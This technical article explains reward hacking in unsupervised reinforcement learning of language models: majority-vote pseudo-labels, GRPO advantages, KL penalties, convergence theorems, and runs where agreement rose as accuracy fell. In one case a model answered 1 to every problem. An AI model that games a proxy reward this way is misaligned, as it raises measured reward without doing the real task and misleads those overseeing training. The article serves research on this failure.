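# Reward hacking in unsupervised reinforcement learning: majority-vote rewards, their safeguards and verifiable rewards

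## How a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself

Unsupervised reinforcement learning trains language models on questions without an answer key. In its best-known form, the developer samples many answers to each question from the model, treats the most common one as correct, and trains the model to give that answer more often. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, by Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), introduced this method at about the same time. The second paper calls its version self-rewarded training, or SRT. Both papers reported large gains in mathematics. However, the reward measures agreement among the model's answers, and the most common answer can be wrong. When Shafayat and colleagues trained for longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward jumped.

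### Training with an answer key

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The product of the token probabilities in a response is the probability of that response, so the model defines a distribution over all possible responses. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training, usually a chain of reasoning that ends in a final answer. Each rollout receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make rollouts with high rewards more probable.

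In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program outside the model that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code the model wrote. For mathematics, the reward is usually binary. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, a verifier gives 1 to a response whose answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 to any other. This reward depends only on the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the right number by a bad argument still gets 1.

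The raw reward is a poor guide to how hard the algorithm should push. A reward of 1 carries little information on a question that the model nearly always gets right, and a lot on a question that it nearly always gets wrong. Training algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which is the reward of a rollout compared with what the policy earns on that prompt on average. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict that average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

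$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This is the group-normalised advantage. Every token of rollout $i$ receives the same $A_i$. A positive value raises the probability of those tokens, and a negative value lowers it. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can go. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the advantage depends only on how a response compares with the other responses to the same prompt.

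Most recipes add a cost for drifting too far. The KL penalty is a multiple, $\beta$, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide, and it grows as the policy moves probability onto responses that were improbable under the reference model. The training objective is then

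$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The strength of the penalty varies a lot between projects. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and Shafayat and colleagues used 0.001, while *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a recipe for RLVR on mathematics, drops the penalty to encourage exploration.

### Why developers want to do without the key

Verified answers are expensive to collect. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call the cost of scaling up human supervision prohibitive, and Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, name clinical diagnostics and aerospace engineering as fields where such answers are especially hard to obtain. He and colleagues also worry that as models reach or pass the level of human specialists, people will become less able to supply reliable answers. Shafayat and colleagues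 argue that a model meant to outperform people will have to train on problems that nobody has solved. Automatic checkers help only partly, since people usually have to design them.

The argument from unsolved problems is more ambitious, but majority voting is probably least suited to it. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex reasoning tasks are often in the minority, as one would expect for questions at the edge of a model's ability. The argument from cost is stronger, because there must be many questions that a given model answers correctly more often than not and for which no one has paid to have the answers written down.

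Voting also needs answers that a program can match exactly. *Semantic Voting* (2025) notes that this restricts the method to tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, so a diagnosis written in prose does not qualify. Zuo and colleagues tested on competition mathematics and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Shafayat and colleagues used competition mathematics alone. All of these have answer keys, which the researchers used for scoring but not for the reward.

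### From voting to training

Majority voting began as a way to get better answers from a model without training it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and took the most frequent final answer. They hypothesized that correct chains, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

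In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used the majority vote to select training data. They sampled 32 chains of reasoning per question from a model of the same size, kept every chain that reached the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on those chains. Accuracy on GSM8K, with voting at test time, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. They acknowledge that the most consistent answer is not necessarily correct. They attribute the improvement to the fact that, on GSM8K, the majority answer was right more often when a larger share of chains reached it, so wrong answers contributed relatively few chains to the training set.

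That was a single round, in which the original model did all the voting. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran two. They paired a response that gave the most popular answer with one that gave the least popular, trained the model to prefer the former, and repeated the process with the updated model. They gave more weight to pairs with a wide margin of votes. Each round made the models more consistent, so a set of eight samples was less likely to contain a dissenting answer that could serve as the rejected response. The team then had to draw eight more samples at a higher temperature (a setting that makes sampling more random) to find one.

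### The majority-vote algorithm

TTRL and SRT replace the rounds with a continuous loop. At each training step the algorithm does the following:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample $N$ rollouts for each from the current policy.
2. Extract the final answer from each rollout.
3. For each prompt, take the most common answer as the pseudo-label, an answer that the algorithm treats as correct although no one has checked it.
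4. Give a reward of 1 to every rollout whose answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 to the others.
5. Convert the rewards into advantages, update the policy, and start again with the updated policy.

The method differs from RLVR only in where the label comes from. Shafayat and colleagues point out that it requires no extra computation, because RLVR already samples roughly 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt.

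The two projects differ in their settings and, more importantly, in what they train on. Zuo and colleagues use test-time training, so they train the model on the same unlabelled questions they then use to evaluate it. Their question sets are small, and the algorithm passes over them many times. For AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems, it makes 80 passes. They take the vote over 64 rollouts, keep 32 of these for the update, and use GRPO. Shafayat and colleagues mostly train on large separate collections, one with 17,398 problems, and measure accuracy on competitions outside the training set. At each step they sample 32 rollouts for each of 16 prompts, use all of them, and compute advantages with RLOO. The algorithm leaves rollouts without a readable answer out of the vote, and skips a prompt if none of its rollouts has a readable answer.

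The procedure doesn't require the winning answer to have much support. In Zuo and colleagues' pseudo-code, a tie goes to whichever answer came first in the sample, so 64 different answers would still yield a pseudo-label.

In this loop, the labels change as the policy changes. Zuo and colleagues regard this as the method's main strength, because a better policy produces better majority votes and therefore better labels. The same feedback also reinforces errors when the majority vote is wrong.

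### Eight rollouts on one question

Suppose the true answer to a question is 7, and eight rollouts end in 12, 12, 12, 7, 5, 9, 20 and 33. The pseudo-label is 12, so the three rollouts that end in 12 receive a reward of 1 and the other five receive 0. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Each rollout that ends in 12 has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each of the others has an advantage of (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77. The table compares these values with those that RLVR would have produced from the true answer.

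| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Advantage from the vote | Reward from the true answer | Advantage from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 3 | 1 | +1.29 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 0 | −0.77 | 1 | +2.65 |
| 5, 9, 20, 33 (wrong) | 1 each | 0 | −0.77 | 0 | −0.38 |

Under the vote, the correct rollout gets the same downward push as the one that answered 33. The exact size of each push depends on the convention used. *OR Else* (2026) notes that group-relative estimates vary with how one computes the standard deviation. Computing it with $G-1$ instead of $G$ would give about +1.21 and −0.72 here. Subtracting the mean without dividing, as in the basic formula that Shafayat and colleagues give, yields +0.625 and −0.375, so the signs stay the same in both cases.

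Half of these eight rewards are still correct. The answers 5, 9, 20 and 33 are wrong, and they receive 0 because they happen to differ from the wrong label too. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit" and use it to explain how TTRL could work on AIME 2024, where the vote is often wrong. They distinguish label accuracy, the fraction of prompts whose pseudo-label is the true answer, from reward accuracy, the fraction of rollouts that receive the same reward as they would from the true answer. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B (an open model specialised in mathematics) began training on AIME 2024, label accuracy was 37% and reward accuracy was 92%. The model's errors were so scattered that its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

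Reward accuracy reaches 92% because nearly all rollouts are wrong and nearly all of them score 0, which makes the figure less reassuring than it seems. When the pseudo-label is wrong, every rollout that scores 1 has a wrong answer, and reward accuracy on that prompt is one minus the share of rollouts giving the label, minus the share giving the true answer (in the example, 1 − 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.5). A high value on such a prompt depends on the rollouts giving many different answers, and training on agreement tends to remove that variety. If the policy moved all its probability to 12, reward accuracy on this question would be zero.

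Three votes out of eight could be an accident of sampling. A larger sample will probably correct the error if 7 is the policy's most probable answer, but it makes the wrong label more likely if the most probable answer is 12. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error and analyse questions with only two possible answers. If each rollout is correct with probability at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$, then a vote over $m$ rollouts is wrong with probability at least $1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. For a policy that is right 40% of the time, the chance of a wrong label is at least 87% with 101 rollouts and at least 98% with 201. They also stress that nobody can generally tell a confident wrong majority from a confident right one without outside information.

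The update makes 12 more likely the next time the question comes up. The majority share $p$ is the fraction of rollouts that give the most common answer. Each majority rollout gets an advantage of $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and each of the others gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so as agreement grows, the update reinforces each majority rollout less and penalizes each of the others more. When seven of eight rollouts answer 12, each of them gets +0.38 and the remaining rollout gets −2.65. If that rollout gave the correct answer, 7, it receives the largest penalty possible in a group of eight.

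When all eight answers agree, every reward is 1 and so is the mean, so every numerator in the formula is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator (Bai and colleagues include one in their statement of the formula) to make the result zero rather than undefined. A unanimous group therefore produces no reward gradient, and only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on the policy through that group.

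With RLVR, the model also learns nothing from a group in which every rollout is wrong, because every rollout earns 0. *Reasoning Curriculum* therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and at least one incorrect rollout. But a reliable answer key would never have rewarded the 12s as the model converged on them. A single 7 in a later group would earn a large positive advantage with the answer key, but a large negative one with the majority vote.

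### Reward hacking and its two forms

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving, or while harming, what the reward was meant to measure. The term does not imply that the model intends to do this. In majority-vote training, the reward measures agreement but is meant to measure correctness. Shafayat and colleagues describe it as a proxy that is correlated with correctness at first but can lose that correlation as the policy optimises the reward. Agreement that earns the reward without depending on correctness can be called degenerate consensus, and it takes two forms that are easy to confuse.

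Wrong-answer lock-in happens on a single prompt, when the policy converges to a wrong answer that was already its most common one, as in the example with 12. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the false but popular answer earns the reward and gains a larger share of the vote over successive rounds. The answer still depends on the question, so a model can be locked in on 12 for one problem and answer the next one correctly.

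A KL penalty of ordinary strength does little to prevent this. Suppose the reference model gives 12 on 37.5% of its rollouts. A policy that always answers 12 then has a divergence of at least $-\ln 0.375 \approx 0.98$ from the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the penalty in the objective above is about 0.04, while the reward rises by 0.625.

In constant-answer collapse, the policy gives the same final answer to nearly every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal under the majority-vote reward. Identical answers always match the majority answer, so every rollout on every prompt earns 1. The collapse doesn't require misleading questions, and the policy also gets questions wrong that the majority used to answer correctly. After the collapse, every group is unanimous, so the reward gives the policy no signal to recover.

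It is less obvious why training should end up there, since a model that always gave its most common answer to each prompt would earn just as much and depart less from the reference model. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that a constant answer may be easier to learn than a consistent solution to each of thousands of different problems, particularly when new prompts keep arriving. Zuo and colleagues viewed the reward more favourably, remarking in their discussion of related work that majority voting mitigates reward hacking. The runs in which Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse are evidence against that as a general claim, though those runs used far larger training sets than TTRL did.

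In a training run without labels, a reward near 1 can mean that the model has learned to solve the problems, that it consistently repeats its old mistakes, or that it gives the same number as its answer to every problem. Reading the outputs is enough to identify the third case, but distinguishing the first two requires independent evidence about which answers are correct.

Majority voting belongs to a wider class of intrinsic rewards, which are computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities. He et al. divide the class into ensemble-based rewards, which compare several rollouts, and certainty-based rewards, which score a single rollout by how confident the model was while producing it. One certainty-based reward is the negative entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the response, which is highest when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each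 step. Another, self-certainty, measures how far that distribution is from uniform, and a third is the probability of the whole response. These rewards need no extractable final answer, so developers can use them where voting is impossible. They rest on the assumption that confident responses tend to be correct. Experiments with PaLM-540B in 2022 gave early evidence that this assumption can fail even where voting works. The length-normalised probabilities of the model's different solutions were so similar that they hardly distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones, while vote counts did distinguish them.

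## What theory says an agreement reward leads to

Many policies earn the highest majority-vote reward, because a policy only has to answer each question the same way every time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so for a set of 30 problems there are $1000^{30} = 10^{90}$ ways to assign one fixed answer to each problem. Each assignment earns a reward of 1 on every rollout. Only one is correct on all 30 problems, and 1,000 give the same number for every problem.

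The constant answer that Shafayat and colleagues identified as optimal is therefore one of very many optima. They expect that continued training can end there, but they don't derive this. Training changes a particular starting model in small steps and may never come near a given optimum, so predicting where it ends requires following the updates.

### How one update changes the majority share

He and colleagues follow them for a single prompt. If the reward stays fixed, the KL-penalised training objective has a known solution:

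$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0. A response that ends in the majority answer therefore gets the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, and any other response gets the factor 1.

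He and colleagues then treat the current policy as the reference for each new step. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the majority answer after $k$ full steps. Then

$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

Each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.72 when $\beta = 1$. A starting share of 0.40 corresponds to odds of 0.67, and one step raises these to 1.81, which is a share of 0.64. The next two steps take the share to 0.83 and 0.93. The calculation is the same whether or not the majority answer is correct. The shares of all the other answers shrink by a common factor, so the ratio between the second and third most common answers stays the same while both fall further behind the first.

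A full step solves the optimisation completely while the label stays fixed. Real training repeats the vote after each gradient update, so He and colleagues assume that each update covers only a fraction of a full step. They call this fraction the step efficiency, $\eta_k$, which lies between 0 and 1.

### Convergence to the first majority answer

Repeating the update gives their main result, Theorem 1, which rests on two assumptions:

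- **A1, majority stability.** The majority answer at every step is the same as at the first step.
- **A2, effective learning.** The probability of the majority answer rises at every step.

According to the theorem, $p_k$ converges to 1 under these assumptions, and the remaining disagreement, $1-p_k$, shrinks geometrically at the rate $e^{-1/\beta}$. In the limit, the policy samples from the reference model's distribution, restricted to responses that end in the first majority answer. Only the final answer is deterministic, although He and colleagues call the limit itself deterministic. The model would still write as many different arguments for 12 as it did before training.

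A2 is too weak for this conclusion. Suppose the share goes from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on, halving the distance to 0.5 each time. It rises at every step but never passes 0.5. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger version of A2, in which the step efficiency never falls below some positive minimum, $\eta_{\min}$. That rules out the example, because its steps cover a smaller and smaller fraction of a full step.

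Even with the stronger assumption, the stated rate applies only to full steps near the end. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the first full step leaves 59% of the disagreement, the second leaves 47% of what remains, and the third leaves 41% of that. The fraction left by each step then approaches $e^{-1}$, or 37%. If each update covered a tenth of the distance, about 94% of the disagreement would survive each step even near the end. The appendix also reverses an inequality by treating the final, fastest rate as a bound on every step, although the early steps are slower. This is easy to repair because the majority answer's share never falls below its starting value. The surviving fraction therefore stays below a fixed number smaller than 1, and convergence is still geometric.

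*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) derives the same limit differently. The paper introduces CoVo, a reward based on intermediate reasoning steps, and uses the limit to argue against plain voting. Proposition 1, labelled "Model Collapse", states that if training rewards the most common sampled answer, the probability of $y^*$, the policy's most likely answer to a prompt, converges to 1. If $y^*$ is wrong, reward hacking follows.

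They prove this for a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable parameter for every possible output, and they assume the KL penalty is negligible. Under gradient ascent, the log-probability of $y^*$ rises at every step and can never exceed 0. From this they conclude that it converges to 0, which would mean a probability of 1. The argument has the same gap as A2, because a rising sequence with an upper bound must converge, but its limit can be below that bound.

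In their setting the conclusion is nevertheless correct, and another formula in their appendix is enough to show it. The formula gives the speed at which probabilities change under continuous gradient ascent. If the vote always finds the policy's most probable answer, it reduces to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2\left[(1-p)^2 + S\right]$$

where $p$ is the probability of the majority answer and $S$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the others. The right-hand side is positive whenever $p$ is below 1, and it can approach zero only if $p$ approaches 1, so the share cannot stall on the way.

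However, the same formula gives a much slower rate than Theorem 1. Near full agreement, the disagreement shrinks at a speed proportional to its square, so going from 5% to 2.5% takes twice as long as going from 10% to 5%. Under geometric convergence, the two would take equally long. Plain gradient ascent with a constant learning rate therefore violates the stronger version of A2 as well. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would change the speed again. It seems best to rely on the limit and ignore the rate. With the $\beta$ of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used, a rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ would mean practically complete agreement after one update.

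The limit of 1 also depends on moving the reference along with the policy. Developers more often keep the reference fixed at the model from before training. The solution above is then the end point rather than the first of many steps, and a share of 0.40 with $\beta = 1$ would stop at 0.64. For the values of $\beta$ that developers use, fixing the reference makes no practical difference. With $\beta = 0.04$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about $7 \times 10^{10}$, and the end point falls short of 1 by less than one part in ten billion.

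He and colleagues checked the assumptions on four randomly chosen problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They trained on one problem at a time for 50 steps, with 1,024 rollouts per step. At the first step, the majority answers' shares ranged from 6.6% to 15.1%. On all four problems, the share rose at each of the first ten steps and the majority answer never changed. By step 50, the shares ranged from 98.5% to 99.8%. Four problems is a small sample, but the runs are good evidence that an answer with little initial support can grow to account for nearly all the rollouts. They are weaker evidence that the majority answer stays the same in ordinary training, which uses far fewer rollouts and many prompts at once.

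### Which voting errors more rollouts can remove

He and colleagues justify A1 with the law of large numbers. They argue that with enough rollouts, the most common sampled answer will be the policy's most probable one, and that it will remain the most probable because its probability keeps rising. A rising probability doesn't guarantee this, because a rival could rise faster and overtake an answer whose probability is below one half. In the idealised versions of training described above, however, every rival loses probability at each step. Sampling is the more serious problem, because with a few dozen rollouts the answer that wins the vote may not be the policy's most probable one. Zhang and colleagues define $y^*$ as the most probable answer when they state Proposition 1, but treat it as the winner of the vote in the proof.

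Wang and colleagues keep them apart in their analysis of questions with two possible answers. Let $m$ be the number of rollouts, which they take to be odd, and $\rho$ the probability that a single rollout is correct. Population-majority bias, $B$, is 1 if the policy's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Finite-rollout variation, $V$, is the probability that the sampled majority differs from the most probable answer. The probability $U$ that the vote produces a wrong label is then exactly

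$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V$$

If the most probable answer is right, the label is wrong only when sampling misses it, so $U = V$. If the most probable answer is wrong, the label is right only when sampling misses it, so $U = 1 - V$. Wang and colleagues also show that variation dies away exponentially as the number of rollouts grows:

$$V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

With 33 rollouts, each correct with probability 0.7, the bound is $e^{-2.64}$, so the vote is wrong less than about 7% of the time. If each is correct with probability 0.3, the vote is wrong more than about 93% of the time. The bound is loose, since an exact binomial calculation gives an error of about 0.8% in the first case and 99.2% in the second.

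The analysis extends to a set of prompts, where $\alpha$ is the fraction on which the policy's most probable answer is wrong. If no prompt is too close to an even split, the average label error approaches $\alpha$ as the number of rollouts grows. Wang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how badly a model trained on such labels will do on new data. The bound includes $\alpha$ as a separate term, which neither more rollouts nor more training prompts reduce. An upper bound doesn't prove that the trained model will do badly, and this one applies to a training objective based on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, not to GRPO.

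Restricting the analysis to two answers simplifies the arithmetic, but mathematics problems can have many possible answers. A model that is right less than half the time must favour the wrong answer when there are only two. If there are a thousand, a model that is right 20% of the time can still produce the right label, provided no wrong answer gets more than 10%. The label then depends on the correct answer's lead over the most common wrong answer.

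Small leads are also unreliable. Suppose the top answer has a probability of 17% and the runner-up 12%, which is plausible for a model whose errors are as scattered as those Zuo and colleagues saw on AIME 2024. With 64 rollouts, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is nearly 7 percentage points, more than the lead, and the runner-up would finish ahead more than a fifth of the time. With the 1,024 rollouts that He and colleagues used in their check, the standard error is under 2 points and the runner-up would rarely finish ahead, so their check largely removed the kind of noise that threatens A1 in practice.

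A few chance votes for the runner-up early in training could put it permanently ahead, because each update reinforces whichever answer won. The policy would then converge on an answer that wasn't originally its most likely one, which could help or hurt depending on which of the two is correct. Neither theory covers this case, since He and colleagues assume that the winner never changes, while Wang and colleagues hold the policy fixed and analyse each update separately. The risk also varies between prompts. Wang and colleagues sampled 32 answers from a small mathematics model to each of 83 AMC competition problems, and the answers were nearly unanimous on some problems and badly split on others.

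### What lock-in does to accuracy

If every prompt converges to the policy's most likely answer at the start of training, accuracy on each prompt ends at either 100% or 0%. Total accuracy therefore ends at the fraction of prompts for which that answer was correct, which is the accuracy the starting model would have had with a vote over unlimited rollouts. For example, if training on GSM8K had made PaLM-540B always give the answer that won its vote, its accuracy with a single chain of reasoning would have risen from 56.5% to about 74.4% and stopped there.

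This process, called sharpening, moves probability towards responses that the model already favours. The idea is older than the convergence theorems. Shafayat and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Huang, Block and colleagues, *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2025), with proposing sharpening as the key to self-improvement. They also build on the idea of a generation-verification gap, which exists when solutions are easier to check than to produce. Majority-vote training uses the vote as the check. Shafayat and colleagues expect a useful training signal as long as voting selects better answers than the model gives on its own.

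Sharpening can therefore help or harm. Accuracy on a prompt rises from 40% to 100% if the correct answer starts as the most likely one with a probability of 40%, but falls from 30% to 0% if the correct answer starts at 30% and a wrong answer is more likely. Whether average accuracy rises depends on the model prior, meaning what the model favours before training and how well its confidence tracks correctness. Average accuracy could also rise and then fall slightly if the prompts on which the model favours a wrong answer converge last.

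He and colleagues conclude that when confidence is poorly aligned with correctness, the same mechanism amplifies errors and leads to model collapse. The amplification of errors follows from the theorem, but collapse follows only if it means locking in wrong answers that were already the most common. In this theory, accuracy on the training prompts can't end below the accuracy of the initial vote, so a model whose vote was right half the time at the start should not end up wrong on almost all of them. If it does, the cause must be something the theorem leaves out.

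He and colleagues extend the sharpening argument to most other intrinsic rewards by writing them in a common form:

$$r(x,y) = \psi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} H(q^i, \pi^i_\theta)\right)$$

Here $H(q,\pi)$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when $\pi$ gives low probability to outcomes that are likely under $q$. The index $i$ runs over tokens or refers to the final answer, $\psi$ is an increasing function, and $\sigma$ is +1 or −1. The rewards differ mainly in the comparison distribution $q$. Self-certainty uses a uniform $q$ with $\sigma = +1$, so it rewards the model for moving away from uniform guessing. A reward based on the log-probability of the response puts all of $q$ on the token the model produced and uses $\sigma = -1$, so it rewards the model for giving that token high probability. Both push the policy towards more concentrated distributions. Majority voting is a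 limiting case in which $q$ and $\pi$ are distributions over final answers.

A policy that ignores the question can still earn the maximum reward under entropy and probability rewards, as it can under majority voting. If it always writes the same text, it has zero entropy and assigns that text a probability of 1.

### Why reward accuracy falls as agreement grows

A wrong label can still give many rollouts the right reward, an effect called "Lucky Hit". The sharpening update also shows how long this effect can last. The table shows the results of full steps with $\beta = 1$ on the earlier example, in which the vote picked 12 and the true answer was 7.

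| Full steps | Share of 12 (the wrong label) | Share of 7 (correct) | Share of other wrong answers | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 62.0% | 7.6% | 30.4% | 30% |
| 2 | 81.6% | 3.7% | 14.7% | 15% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 1.5% | 6.1% | 6% |

Zuo and colleagues report a label accuracy of 37% and a reward accuracy of 92% on AIME 2024 at the start of training, which shows how much their method depended on scattered errors. Every reward is correct on a prompt with a correct label, so these prompts contribute 37 of the 92 percentage points. The other 55 come from the 63% of prompts with wrong labels, where reward accuracy therefore averaged about 87%. Only about 13% of the rollouts on those prompts gave either the wrong label or the true answer. If the policy came to give its initial label on every rollout, reward accuracy on those prompts would fall to zero.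 Total reward accuracy would then fall from 92% to 37%, because reward accuracy equals label accuracy when all rollouts on each prompt agree.

High reward accuracy also doesn't mean that the correct answer becomes more likely. In the table, the share of 7 falls from 12.5% to 7.6% in the first step, when half the rewards are right. When the label is wrong, the idealised update lowers the probability of every other answer, including the correct one, even if reward accuracy on the prompt is 87%. An answer key would also make 5, 9, 20 and 33 less likely, but it would transfer their probability to 7, while the vote transfers it to 12. Any benefit from "lucky" rewards on a wrongly labelled prompt must come either from noise in the vote or from effects on other prompts, for instance because the update discourages a careless habit that produced many different errors. Effects on other prompts are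 possible in a real network, but not in a model with separate parameters for each prompt.

### Why the theorems do not predict a constant answer

Under Theorem 1, training converges to wrong-answer lock-in whenever the first majority answer is wrong. It converges to a constant answer only if the same answer led on every prompt from the start. Zhang and colleagues' example of how a model can exploit voting is answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Under Proposition 1, a model would not reach this outcome, because each prompt keeps its own leading answer. If A1 were true on every prompt of an ordinary training set, constant-answer collapse could not happen.

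The KL penalty might enforce the same thing in practice, since a constant answer takes the model much further from its starting point than lock-in does. The following calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, gives the minimum penalty for a constant answer. Suppose the reference model is fixed and gives a certain answer with probability $q$. A policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/q)$ from the reference, so the penalty is at least $\beta \ln(1/q)$. The policy attains this minimum if it reproduces the reference model's responses that end in that answer, with the same relative probabilities.

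Suppose the initial favourite has a share of 0.4, and the reference model gives the constant answer to this question once in a million attempts. A policy that always gives the favourite and one that always gives the constant answer both earn a reward of 1, while the untrained model earns about 0.4 with no penalty.

| $\beta$ | Minimum penalty for lock-in ($q = 0.4$) | Minimum penalty for the constant answer ($q = 10^{-6}$) | Difference |
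|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (Shafayat and colleagues) | 0.0009 | 0.0138 | 0.013 |
| 0.04 (*DeepSeekMath*) | 0.037 | 0.553 | 0.516 |

At 0.001, the penalty hardly separates lock-in from the constant answer. After the penalty, lock-in scores 0.999 and the constant answer 0.986, both far above the untrained model's 0.4. At 0.04, lock-in scores 0.96 but the constant answer only 0.45, barely above the untrained model. A strong penalty might therefore prevent constant-answer collapse, but it would not favor correct answers. If the true answer has a reference probability of 0.2 and a wrong one has 0.4, the penalty is smaller for the wrong one.

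The result depends on the choice of $q$, and a real penalty is an average over prompts. An answer such as 0 or 1 is plausible for many problems and may have a reference probability much higher than one in a million, which would make the penalty for collapse even smaller.

The figures in the table are also minimum values. The divergence is much larger if a collapsed model writes text that the reference model would never produce, and it may do so. Shafayat and colleagues found nearly random tokens in front of the repeated answer. If a response has 1,000 tokens and each adds 2 units of divergence, the total is 2,000. With $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty is then 2, twice the highest possible reward, so the policy would score worse than the untrained model.

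But implementations may average the divergence over tokens instead of summing it, which gives the same response a divergence of 2 and a penalty of 0.002. Shafayat and colleagues report the divergence in their runs as an average per token. If an implementation also uses this average to compute the penalty, the collapsed model receives almost no penalty for its random text. The same nominal $\beta$ can therefore produce penalties that differ by a factor of a thousand or more, which makes $\beta$ hard to compare between projects.

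The penalty is too weak to stop a constant answer, but that doesn't explain why training would move towards one. The most plausible reason is that all prompts share the same weights. If a model has learned to always give its most common answer to each prompt it has seen, it may still earn only 0.4 on a new prompt on which its answers are split. A model that always answers 0 earns 1 on the new prompt immediately. The difference of 0.6 is more than forty times the extra penalty of 0.013. Gradient ascent doesn't optimise for future prompts, but each batch reinforces any change that raises agreement on all prompts. It reinforces a change specific to one prompt only when that prompt comes up again. This supports the conjecture by Shafayat and colleagues that a steady supply of new questions encourages collapse.

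An agreement reward doesn't make collapse to a constant answer inevitable, because the model could also raise agreement everywhere by becoming less random and settling on its favourite answer to each new question. Its answers would then still depend on the questions. In one relevant experiment, He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, fixed the rewards according to those initial votes, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, which they take as confirmation that training can reach the solution for a fixed reward. Accuracy on three mathematics competitions outside the training set fell to zero. The solution describes each training prompt separately and doesn't explain this fall, so the damage must have spread through the shared weights. However, that many updates on the same old rollouts might have ruined the model even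 with better labels, so the experiment can't show whether new prompts push a model towards a constant answer.

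## Training runs in which agreement rose and accuracy fell

### A model that answered 1 to everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, using the majority vote as the only reward. They tracked accuracy, averaged over 32 answers per question, on three competitions outside the training set (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC). At first, accuracy rose about as fast as in a parallel run that used the answer key. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed on all three competitions, while the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped.

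By step 1,200, the model gave the final answer 1 to every prompt, along with a few incoherent tokens. One prompt asks how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5. The untrained model began a sensible derivation that leads to 8 if completed. The collapsed model wrote "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. Another prompt asks for the value of $2^3-1^3+4^3-3^3+\dots+18^3-17^3$, which is 3,159. The untrained model answered 4,046, so both models got this question wrong.

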